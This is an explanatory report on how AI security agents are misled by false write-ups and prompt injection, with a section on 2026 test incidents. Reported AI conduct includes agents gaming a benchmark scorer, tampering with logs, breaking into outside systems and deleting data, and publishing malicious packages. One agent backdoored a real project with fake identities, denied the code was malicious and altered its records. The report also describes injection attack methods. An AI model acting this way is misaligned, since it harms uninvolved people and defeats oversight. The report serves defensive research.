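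The explanation is plausible, but some of its agreement with the data is built in, because Park and colleagues assigned the real vulnerabilities to the rows of this table partly according to whether the agents had accepted the claims. The set is also small, with one false claim for each vulnerability. In parts of the experiment, the researchers removed correct write-ups from the library, which makes a false one more persuasive than it would be on the open web. Agents adopted fewer false claims when they could find competing accounts, as they usually can for an old, well-documented flaw. In the first days after a disclosure, however, there may be no correct account to find.

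In five of the hacking challenges, adoption of the false claims fell from 100% to almost zero when the researchers told the agent to separate the claims it could verify from those it could not. After setting the write-up aside, the agent could still work from the challenge's source code. With a newly announced flaw in closed-source software, the same instruction might make the agent admit that it does not know, but it would not help the agent determine whether the server is safe.

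## Instructions hidden in the material an agent reads

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads to try to control what the agent does, whereas a false write-up leads the agent to a bad decision by misinforming it about a flaw. Security agents are especially vulnerable because they read unvetted pages and code, often with permission to run commands. Researchers have turned several of these agents against their operators. An early attack put obvious commands on a web page, while more recent ones use documentation that would look normal to most people.

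### A website that attacked its tester

CAI (Cybersecurity AI) is an open-source framework for agents that scan systems, find flaws and exploit them. Oracle's Per Mannermaa Rynning discovered that a website could take over a CAI agent that was testing it, and reported the problem to CAI's developers. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, then tried 14 versions of the attack.

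In the researchers' main example, the agent first checks the site's basic details and sees nothing unusual, so it requests the whole page. The page includes a passage made to look like a system notice, with a vulnerability warning and an encoded command. The agent decodes the command and prepares to run it. Running it would give the site's owner control of the tester's computer, so the researchers stopped the test at that point. In another version, the agent sent its settings, including a secret key, to the researchers' server. An attack took about 20 seconds on average.

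Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tried each version of the attack ten times and succeeded in 128 of 140 attempts (91.4%). They also report a 100% success rate, meaning that every version worked at least once. The versions fall into seven categories that differ mainly in how the attacker disguises the command. Undisguised commands worked in all 20 attempts and instructions in code comments worked in seven out of ten, but these samples are too small to rank the categories with much confidence. It is also unclear what protection the agent had, because they describe the systems as unprotected in the results section but say earlier that the attacks got past active guardrails.

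### Why planted evidence is persuasive

An encoded command in a web page looks like a discovery to an agent searching for vulnerabilities, though it would seem out of place to one booking a flight. The CAI agent reported that it had found a flaw and began decoding the command to see what it did.

A human tester might well have decoded it too. The agent's mistake was preparing to run the command, which would have connected the tester's computer to the attacker's and done nothing to the website. The agent had standing instructions to exploit flaws automatically where possible, and it confused evidence of an attack with a means of carrying one out. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think this happens partly because models are trained on thousands of security documents in which somebody finds a flaw and then runs a command to exploit it.

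CAI already labelled all website content with an instruction to treat it as data, but the agent still followed the planted instructions. The researchers believe the label made matters worse because the model took it as a sign that the content was trustworthy. They infer this from the agent's behaviour, but comparing runs with and without the label would have been better evidence.

A simpler explanation for why the label did not help is that a security agent is supposed to act on data. If the agent concludes that the data reveals a vulnerability, and its operator has told it to exploit vulnerabilities, it can run the attacker's command while still treating the page as data. The label identifies the kind of text, but the agent needs to know whether the text is deceptive. An attacker can also imitate a label, since it is only text.

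Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning trace the weakness to attention, the calculation with which a language model decides how much each token should influence the others:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

*Q* represents the information relevant to each token, *K* what each token can be matched on, and *V* the information it can pass on. Multiplying *Q* by *K* gives a score for every pair of tokens, which is then divided by the square root of *d*ₖ, the length of the vectors in *K*. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The formula has no term for who wrote a token, so a word from an attacker's page can get as much weight as one from the operator.

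Labels may still help even though a model has no built-in barrier, because the vectors behind *Q*, *K* and *V* come from training and can carry information about where a token came from. In a test by Khodayari and colleagues, models summarising web pages followed planted instructions in up to 8% of cases when they received a page as plain text. The rate was 0.2% to 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which presumably helped the models see what was part of the page. Clues about the source can make an attack less likely to succeed, but they cannot rule it out.

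### The four-layer defence

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning built a four-layer defence for CAI. The first layer is a sandbox. The second searches fetched pages for known signs of injection before the agent reads them. The third stops the agent from saving scripts that would decode and run hidden commands. The fourth checks the agent's inputs for suspicious text, partly with a language model, and blocks certain risky commands in its output.

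With all four layers in place, none of the 140 attacks succeeded. A sandbox does not prevent an agent from following an instruction, so the other three layers probably stopped the attacks. The defence added an average delay of 12.3 milliseconds, which is too short for a large model to have read every page, so the system presumably uses its model on only some of them. The reported false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs wrongly flagged, was below 0.1%.

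A score of 0 out of 140 is weaker evidence than it appears, because it comes from ten repetitions of 14 attacks that the designers of the defence already knew. Even if those 14 were a random sample of all possible attacks, the result would be compatible with almost one in five new attacks getting through, at 95% confidence. They were not, and a real attacker could study the filters' open-source code and write an attack that gets past them.

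Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call the defence fragile, expect new model abilities to create new ways around it, and note that it blocks attacks without removing the underlying weakness. They also think the economics favour attackers, who can reuse one successful technique against every user of the same tool. CAI has thousands of users, so a single malicious server could collect secret keys from many security teams when their agents test it.

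### Friendly Fire

By 2026, at least one leading agent could recognise a crude injection. In May, reports emerged that the maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, had added an instruction for AI agents to delete the tests and code that used the tool. According to the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation that studies AI policy, Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not. The institute then showed that Claude Code was still vulnerable to a less obvious attack, which it called Friendly Fire.

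Two of its researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, published the attack on 8 July 2026. They took a copy of geopy, a Python library that finds the coordinates of addresses, and added a few files. One was a program that would run an attacker's code, although nothing in geopy itself used it. They then asked each agent to test the library's security.

The library's documentation now recommended a script as a security check. The script referred to several well-known code-checking tools, but it also started the malicious program. Other planted material made the program look like an ordinary part of the project. The agent read the documentation, inspected the script, decided it was safe and ran it as part of the review, although the text contained no command to do so.

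The attack worked on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. The researchers designed it for Sonnet 4.6 and did not need to change it for the other models. Both agents were standard installations on Linux, without plug-ins or special configuration files. Claude Code ran in "auto-mode" and Codex in "auto-review", where a classifier allows commands it rates as safe and refers only the riskier ones to a person. The two companies present these modes as safer than letting the agent run without restrictions and more practical than asking for approval at every step. The classifiers presumably classed running a project's own security script during a security review as routine.

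Sonnet 5 sometimes noticed that the added files did not belong to the original geopy, and Opus 4.8 sometimes noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both ran the program anyway. Models in the Honeyquest study had similarly attacked lines that they had just named as possible traps, but wrong answers in that study had no consequences, whereas running this program gave an attacker control of the machine.

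Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 also found no attempts at prompt injection in the source code when the researchers asked them directly. This is not very surprising, because the planted text was a plain recommendation to contributors. The danger lay in the program it led to, and a question about suspicious instructions directs the model's attention away from that program.

Milanov and Khlaaf showed that the attack can work on four leading models. They repeated it "numerous times, with success", but do not give a success rate. The wording of the request may also matter. Running a project's own checks is a normal part of security testing, and an agent allowed only to read the code might not have run anything.

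The best source for measured attack success rates is *Trojan Horse*, a study of poisoned repositories by Yang and colleagues. Attacks succeeded 65% of the time against Claude Code and 75% of the time against a DeepSeek agent, using software that repeatedly adjusted how the attacks were disguised.

The institute contacted Anthropic and OpenAI and offered to help them reproduce the attack, although the attack fell outside both companies' policies for reporting security flaws. Neither the institute's report nor Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* includes a reply from either company. An earlier group of attacks used Claude Code's configuration files, and Anthropic issued three patches for them in six months. Friendly Fire is harder to patch because agents have to read documentation to do their work.

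Attackers can also reach users by altering software they already trust, as happened in two attacks in spring 2026, one on thousands of GitHub repositories and one on the PyTorch Lightning library. A company might respond by having an agent inspect every update before installing it. With an attack like Friendly Fire, the inspection itself would trigger the malicious program.

### Should defenders stop using agents?

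The AI Now Institute believes that changes to the models cannot fix the problem. It recommends against giving an agent untrusted material if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, if people use its output for security decisions, or if the output goes into an automated process that does not check it. The institute thinks having a person approve each command would not be enough, because people tend to trust automated advice and grow tired of answering requests. In a shorter summary, the institute advises organisations not to use agents for cyber defence at all.

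Even the narrower recommendation would rule out most of what security agents do. An agent that cannot run commands still informs a security decision when it reads a web advisory and suggests an upgrade.

Eljan Mahammadli, head of AI provenance at Polygraf AI, agrees that a model update cannot fix the weakness but disagrees that the weakness makes agents unfit for defence. Mahammadli told Infosecurity Magazine that the mistake is to put untrusted data, the ability to run commands and access to sensitive systems in one process guarded only by a classifier. A company could instead separate these three and control what the agent does as it runs.

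The experiment supports Mahammadli's position better than the institute's. It tested agents that could run commands and read untrusted files in the same session, so it shows that this arrangement is unsafe, but not that an agent in a locked-down environment would be equally dangerous. The institute responds that sandboxes have flaws too. It cites two published vulnerabilities in Claude Code's own sandbox and points out that an attacker who can already run code inside a sandbox is well placed to look for a way out. This warning is fair, but Friendly Fire did not attempt an escape.

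The institute also argued that AI's benefits to attackers were still unproven, so defenders had no urgent need to accept these risks. This point became weaker in the following months, when the ARTEX intrusions and the exploit_agent framework came to light. Defenders who give up agents now have to match the speed of attackers who use them.

### Following the suggested repair

An agent can also run an attacker's code while trying to fix an error, as Claude Code did in the demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) explains how three ordinary-looking parts combined to produce the attack.

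The first part was a set of setup notes for an invented software package. The second was the package itself, which would not work until it was initialised and displayed an error message with the command to do so, as many genuine packages do. The third was a setup script that fetched a setting from outside the repository and ran it as a command. The developer had asked Claude Code only to get the project running. Claude Code installed the package, hit the error and ran the suggested command, which gave the attacker control of the developer's account. The developer saw a message that the environment was ready.

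An attacker with this access could steal passwords and keys, or install something to keep that access. Because the harmful command is stored outside the repository, the attacker can change it without touching the repository. Someone could inspect the project, find the outside setting harmless, and run a different command the next day.

Hall and Engelbrecht overstate their case when they write that no scanner or human reviewer could catch the attack. The repository did not contain the final command, but it did contain the script that fetched and ran it. A careful reviewer would object to a script that runs whatever an outside server sends. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware* adds that a company with tight control of its network might also catch the attack, though few developers work on such networks.

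The demonstration shows that an agent may act after checking very little. Claude Code evaluated an error message and a plausible fix, but the dangerous step came later in the chain. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the user everything a setup command will run, including the contents of any scripts and anything those scripts download. They give no success rate, and an agent that opened the script first might have stopped.

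If the agent in the Tarnbrook example has to build an old version of the library, it will probably need several repairs of this kind. Each repair it finds online is a stranger's suggestion of what to run, and the agent is most likely to accept it when it cannot continue its task otherwise.

### Addresses that nobody owns

In the 0DIN demonstration, the attacker wrote the instructions. A finding from August 2026 shows that instructions can be dangerous even if an honest company wrote them. It concerns llms.txt, a text file that some websites publish for AI agents. A software company's file typically describes the product and explains how to install it, so that the agent does not have to read all the documentation.

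Researchers at Pandex searched these files for installation instructions that pointed to unregistered software packages or web addresses. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that they checked 8,265 files on 6,214 sites belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and Fortune 500 companies. On 120 of those sites, or about 2%, a file pointed to at least one unregistered name. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives 8,565 files, so one of the two file counts may contain a typo. It also reports 237 faulty references, which is probably higher than the number of sites because a file can contain several references and because the count includes mistyped or outdated names.

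Such errors have ordinary causes. A company renames a package but forgets to update the file, or lets an old web address expire. Someone makes a copying mistake, or a language model that helped write the documentation invents a name. Whoever then registers the name can control what readers of the file install.

Pandex registered some of the names and published harmless packages that reported back whenever someone installed them. According to Tom's Hardware, the first report arrived within four minutes. According to TechRadar, reports came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour and later from a few dozen more. The agents that installed the packages included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. The earliest report may have come from an automated scanner, since scanners also download new packages, but the researchers traced later reports to agents inside company networks.

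An agent that checks for the usual warning signs may find none, because the file is on the company's real website, the instruction is relevant, and the package has the exact name the company gave. Coding agents seem better at checking names than at checking who is behind them. *AI coding agents cannot tell good setup instructions from malicious ones*, by guillermopower, summarises a test in which agents caught a misspelt package name in a project's list of components in all 270 runs, but almost always installed software from untrusted sources. This is a second-hand account, but it fits the Pandex results. A model can memorise the correct spelling of a popular package, but it cannot know from its training who registered an obscure one last week.

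Security advisories can go wrong in the same way, since many recommend a package or link to a tool. Suppose the Tarnbrook advisory links to a free program that checks whether a server is vulnerable, and the program's author later lets its web address expire. If a criminal then registers the address, the advisory's link now leads to malware. The advisory's text hasn't changed, so an agent that compared it with the original would find no difference.

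Companies may not watch these files closely. *The file nobody watches* (webhosting.today, 2026) examined 736 hosting and infrastructure companies, found that 110 published an llms.txt file, and concluded that none of the 110 would notice a change to it. "None" is probably too strong, because an outside audit can establish that a file has no digital signature but can hardly rule out internal monitoring.

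Most of these files may not matter much, because agents rarely read them. Ahrefs' *97% of llms.txt Files Never Get Read (137,000 Sites Analyzed)* is based on server logs and traffic data. But that figure covers all kinds of websites, and a few popular software sites could account for most of the reading. Some agents may also have found the faulty names in ordinary documentation, which probably contains the same mistakes.

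TechRadar's account suggests two remedies. Companies can correct their documentation, and agents can stop treating documentation as something to execute. TechRadar expects the first to help more, at least in the near future. But a company can correct only its own files, and it may not learn that a name has lapsed until someone else has claimed it.

### Websites that have helped before

A dishonest website may be more persuasive if it first gives an agent useful advice. In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) built sites that gave an agent five pieces of correct advice about its task, each of which the agent could check. They then used the sites to request an action that the task did not require and the user had not allowed, such as sending data outside the company or running untrusted code.

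The researchers tested three agents on 56 office tasks, trying each task up to twice. Codex with GPT-5.5 took the harmful step in 48 tasks, ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash in 38, and QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus in 34. The attack's average success rate was 71.4%, higher than for any of the more direct injection attacks tested for comparison. The agents were also more likely to comply after a site had helped them, which Xu and colleagues describe as behaviour resembling trust. When the researchers prevented web content from authorising sensitive actions, the attack's success rate fell to zero and the agents still completed every task.

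The attacker in this study had unusual advantages. Each site was written for one task, and the agents searched a small private copy of the web where the sites were easy to find. On the open web, the attacker would have to predict what an agent will look up and get a page high enough in the search results. This may be easier for vulnerability research than for office work. When a serious flaw becomes public, thousands of agents will probably search for the same CVE number on the same day, and a page with several correct facts about the flaw could attract many of them.

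The tactic also defeats spot checks. An agent that tests the first few statements in a write-up and finds them accurate has some reason to believe the rest, but an accurate version number is no evidence that the command at the bottom of the page is safe. The MUT-1244 repositories took advantage of the same weakness by combining working exploits with hidden malware.

### What is on the live web

Researchers ran the attacks on CAI, Friendly Fire and the 0DIN demonstration under their own control, so nobody was harmed. Pandex's packages ran inside real companies but only reported back. Fewer cases involve actual misuse. Tom's Hardware reports that Pandex found one faulty reference that somebody had already used to distribute malware. The jqwik instruction was in published software, where any agent could read it, and the SolanaCry repository gave criminals access to developers' computers. None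 of these cases has a reliable victim count, and an operator may never learn that an agent followed a planted instruction.

Khodayari and colleagues provide the best evidence on how common injected text is. They searched about half of a public web archive from October 2025 and confirmed injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about one in 124,000. An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would encounter one about every four months. The affected pages belonged to only 285 of 24.8 million hosts (separate site addresses). In four-fifths of cases, the text came from the site's operator rather than from someone posting on it.

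The researchers also used two search services that scan internet-connected machines directly, which brought the total to 15,387 instances. Most of these had little to do with theft.

| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it from using personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
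| Replace its task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or other data | 13 | 10 |

Some instances have more than one purpose, so the numbers add up to more than the total. The first row includes 157 attempts, on 24 hosts, to make a system run a destructive command or something similar. These attempts, about 1% of the collection, are the closest to the attacks on security agents. Many of the others come from website owners trying to stop automated visitors from copying their content.

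The wording of the instructions was repetitive, with 54 templates covering 95% of all instances. About 70% of instances were in parts of a page that a browser does not display, and the owners of other pages made the text tiny or matched its colour to the background. A person who opened a page to check what the agent had read would usually have seen nothing odd.

This count measures crude injections better than dangerous ones. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases associated with prompt injection, then checked the matches. A recommendation to run a project's security script contains none of these phrases, and neither does an installation instruction with an unregistered package name. The study would therefore have missed the planted text in Friendly Fire and the faulty references that Pandex found, so it cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

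Searching for suspicious phrases also produces many false alarms. Of the 31,206 matches, about half were harmless, often because the page was a tutorial or news article about prompt injection. A security agent reads more of these pages than most people do. If its operator blocked every page containing such a phrase, the agent would lose access to much of the published research on prompt injection.

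Files written for AI agents also contain some injected text. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt*, which covers roughly 584,000 of these files, found that a small share contained instructions aimed at the model reading them. Another 2.54%, or nearly 15,000, were on parked domains (registered addresses with no real website) and advertised those domains to agents. These advertisements are far from malware, but they suggest that some people already expect agents to read these files and respond to offers in them.

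Models followed the injections on ordinary pages in at most 8% of Khodayari and colleagues' tests, whereas the CAI attacks worked 91% of the time. The studies used different systems, so the gap could have several causes, but one is probably how well the injected text fit the agent's task. A security agent is looking for vulnerabilities, so a supposed vulnerability is relevant to its work in a way that an instruction to produce random numbers is not relevant to summarizing a web page. An attacker who wants to reach a security agent can also put the injection on a page about a newly announced flaw, where the average rate for the whole web is a poor guide to the risk.

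## Incidents in security tests with live internet access

Prompt injections and fake exploits mostly endanger the agent's operator. An agent with live internet access can also harm people who have nothing to do with its task, and this happened during several security tests in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's models broke into the systems of several companies, and an agent in a British government test tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. False information from the web played little part in these incidents, although false statements by the testers explain some of what happened.

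### Why testers allow internet access

As with hacking contests, a test without internet access may underestimate what an agent could do for an attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute gives this as its reason for allowing access in the test that led to the attempted backdoor. According to its *Incident Report*, the agents also needed to download tools. Internet access also lets agents read advisories that are too recent to appear in their training data or in an old copy of the web.

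These tests also put outsiders at risk. Unlike the owner of the test network, the owner of a website that the agent finds in a search has not agreed to an attack and probably doesn't know that the test exists. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, its models broke into three organisations, and the two that the company managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet, Anthropic and a contractor left a connection open by mistake, and OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

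### Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days, without payment. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents developed a cheat for the whole benchmark within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting cheats.

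About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they also broke into several other outside computers over five days. METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, whereas early accounts suggested that they were looking for the test's answers.

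An agent could act on that motive without being mistaken about the target. The agents had read one another's messages, and at least one decided that another was acting maliciously and refused to take part. The others could presumably have reached the same conclusion. This incident is therefore poor evidence that false web content leads agents into attacks, though it shows how quickly an idea can spread among agents that read the same page.

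Logs may not reliably show what an agent did. The investigators classed 7% of the transcripts they examined as spoofed, and Greenblatt mentions attempts to tamper with logs.

### Tests that were supposed to be offline

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found. In each, the model had a capture-the-flag challenge to solve, and Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. The model did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the challenges.

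| Model | What it had found | What it appears to have believed | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company with the same name as its fictional target | The company was real but part of the exercise | The company, whose user data it copied and whose records it deleted |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Setup notes that named a package which did not exist | The internet was simulated, or so it wrote | 15 systems that ran its package, including one at a security company |
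| An internal research model | Real systems, after it failed to reach its fictional target | It was on a copy of the internet, until late in the run | One company, whose application it broke into |

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

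The Mythos 5 case began with the same kind of error that Pandex found in real companies' files for AI agents. The fictional company's notes included an instruction for new employees to install a Python package that nobody had registered. This allowed Mythos 5 to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company's machines to install it. But it had to publish the package on PyPI, the real public collection from which most Python software comes. The package was available for about an hour, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of the systems that ran the package to get into a security company's database.

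Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the organisations vouching for the websites' identities and because the machines' clocks showed 2026. Both the organisations and the date were genuine. A model trained on older data is likely to encounter later dates and unfamiliar names on the real internet, so neither was good evidence of a simulation.

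In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. The models had been misinformed, and none of the prompts had stated which systems were in scope. A realistic-looking company might well be part of a hacking exercise.

Anthropic withdrew that judgement on 9 September. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed individual outputs from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. The false statement about internet access can explain why Mythos 5 started with the wrong belief, but not why it kept that belief against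 so much evidence.

Better information might have made more difference with Opus 4.7, which identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorised. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The internal research model stopped on its own after identifying its target as real, but that may have been chance, because it continued in most of the reruns.

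### An attack on the wrong project

The target in AISI's test was also fictional. The institute ran seven models 122 times in total on two cyber ranges (simulated company networks), with the models' usual filters against hacking switched off.

One agent, running on Mythos 5, searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent found one developer's repository, whose name matched a keyword from the range's theme. That led it to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the agent's DNS cache, a record of internet names a machine has recently looked up. Neither developer was connected with AISI, but the agent concluded that a machine in the range would automatically install an update to software that one of them maintained. It expected that putting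 a backdoor, or hidden way in, in that software would give it control of the machine.

The names the agent found were accurate, but it wrongly inferred a connection from them. GitHub has so many repositories that a search for almost any keyword will find one. Applying an advisory to another product with a similar name is the same kind of error, but here the error led to an attack on an unrelated party.

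The agent spent 34 hours trying to get its code into the project. It offered the code together with a real bug fix and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied this and altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files to people directly and wrote prompt injections for other people's AI coding tools. The maintainer rejected the code, which would have compromised the project's developers and anyone who later downloaded the installers. AISI found no real-world harm, though the maintainer and others must have lost some time.

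AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The other two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures should not be read as rates for the two models, because AISI has not shown that they were tested under matching conditions, as The Hacker News points out, and the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, which later agents found and used.

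Those later agents did act on unverified text from the web, although it came from another agent in the same test. In a number of runs, an error in the testers' prompt also misled the agent into believing that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. In other runs, the agent had the instructions it needed and still took unsanctioned action. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well.

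### Would better information have stopped it?

Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if the testers had invented them. If it really believed this, clearer evidence that they were real should have changed its behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026).

A long-running agent regularly condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns on a simulated internet. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

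With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section that said not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause real harm. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, possibly in part because it more often suspected that its behaviour was being tested.

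Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the repository contained a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, and the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. But human programmers use these files too. The general rule for weighing a piece of evidence *E* is:

odds of "simulated" after seeing *E* = odds before × P(*E* | simulated) / P(*E* | real)

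Here P(*E* | simulated) is the probability of finding the file if the maintainer is simulated, and P(*E* | real) is the probability if the maintainer is real. If the two are equal, the fraction is 1 and the file should not change the model's estimate of whether the maintainer is real. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would have favoured each conclusion some of the time, so the researchers suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches conclusions that let it continue.

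Because the reruns were simulated, a model might suspect a test even while answering a question according to the evidence in its summary. This weakness is hard to avoid. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. Even so, the results make it unlikely that Mythos 5 attacked the project simply because it lacked information.

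### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes further cases from evaluations and from the company's own everyday use of Claude. It sorts them into four categories: Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

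The best-known case took place on 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been asked to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. A spam filter stopped the tip, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later.

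In this incident, which was not a hacking test, the false information came from Claude, and the police had to detect it. The police site and its form were real, and nothing suggests that a false page misled Claude. Claude had instructions to invent something to do on the site, so it may have treated the form as practice material.

### Taking agents offline

In August, Anthropic made tests without internet access the default for cybersecurity evaluations, both its own and those run by partners with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) allows exceptions where a test needs the web, but only after the company and the partner have considered whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its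 internal evaluations in October.

The August rules also address the kind of false statement that contributed to the July incidents. Testers should now write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network, whereas the old wording becomes false and may lead the agent to misinterpret everything it finds online. Testers must also state which targets and actions are in scope, and check that the task can be solved, because agents often look for a way around an impossible one.

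UK AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. Staff must justify it each time, and the institute is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) adds that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

A ban on internet access would have prevented the AISI incident, but it would not have been enough in the other two tests. Anthropic already believed that its tests were offline, and OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. Testers therefore also have to verify that the connection is closed and detect when an agent opens it.

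An agent's reasoning can mislead some of the monitors watching it. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the July incidents. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated. An agent makes much the same mistake when it relies on a write-up without checking it. Network traffic is harder to explain away, and AISI discovered the attempted backdoor through unusual data leaving one of its systems.

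### What an offline test misses

An offline test can't show how an agent handles a fake exploit uploaded that morning or an advisory the vendor has just corrected. This seriously limits its value for studying how agents use vulnerability information.

Saved web pages can partly replace live internet access. An agent mostly needs to read to research a flaw, whereas the worst harm in the Mythos 5 cases came from publishing a package and submitting code to a project. A private collection of real and false advisories would let researchers test the agent's judgement without letting it contact strangers. However, the researchers have to guess which pages the agent will need, and gaps in the collection may reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

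Models may behave differently when they think their environment is simulated. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do so on the real internet. But they might also call a real environment simulated, as Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, partly because some models say this in real use.

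These are good reasons to make offline tests more realistic, but weaker reasons to let agents act on the live web. Testers can accept a less accurate score, but the open-source maintainer never agreed to take part. If a test needs live access, noticing a problem early may matter more than responding quickly. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agent had spent 34 hours on its attack.

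## Testing a claimed vulnerability before acting on it

The agents in the *Poisoned Playbooks* study never ran the software to check a write-up's claims about its behaviour. An agent can often check such claims by building a private copy of the affected program and trying to reproduce the flaw there. By 2025 this was cheap enough to do for hundreds of CVEs. But a test can appear to succeed for reasons unrelated to the flaw, so a careful tester also runs it on the patched version.

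### How CVE-GENIE reproduces a flaw

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) presents CVE-GENIE, a group of agents that divide the work of reproducing published CVEs. The system first gathers the CVE record, the source code of an affected version, and any advisory, PoC or patch that the record links to. One agent condenses this material into notes for the others. The next agents rebuild the affected software on an isolated virtual machine and get it running.

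Another agent then tries to reproduce the flaw, following the published PoC if there is one and studying the code if there isn't. Finally, an agent writes a checking program that runs the attempt and releases a secret string only if the attempt had the expected effect, much as a CTF challenge does. For a flaw that let strangers delete data, the program added a record to the database, ran the attempt, and checked whether the record was gone.

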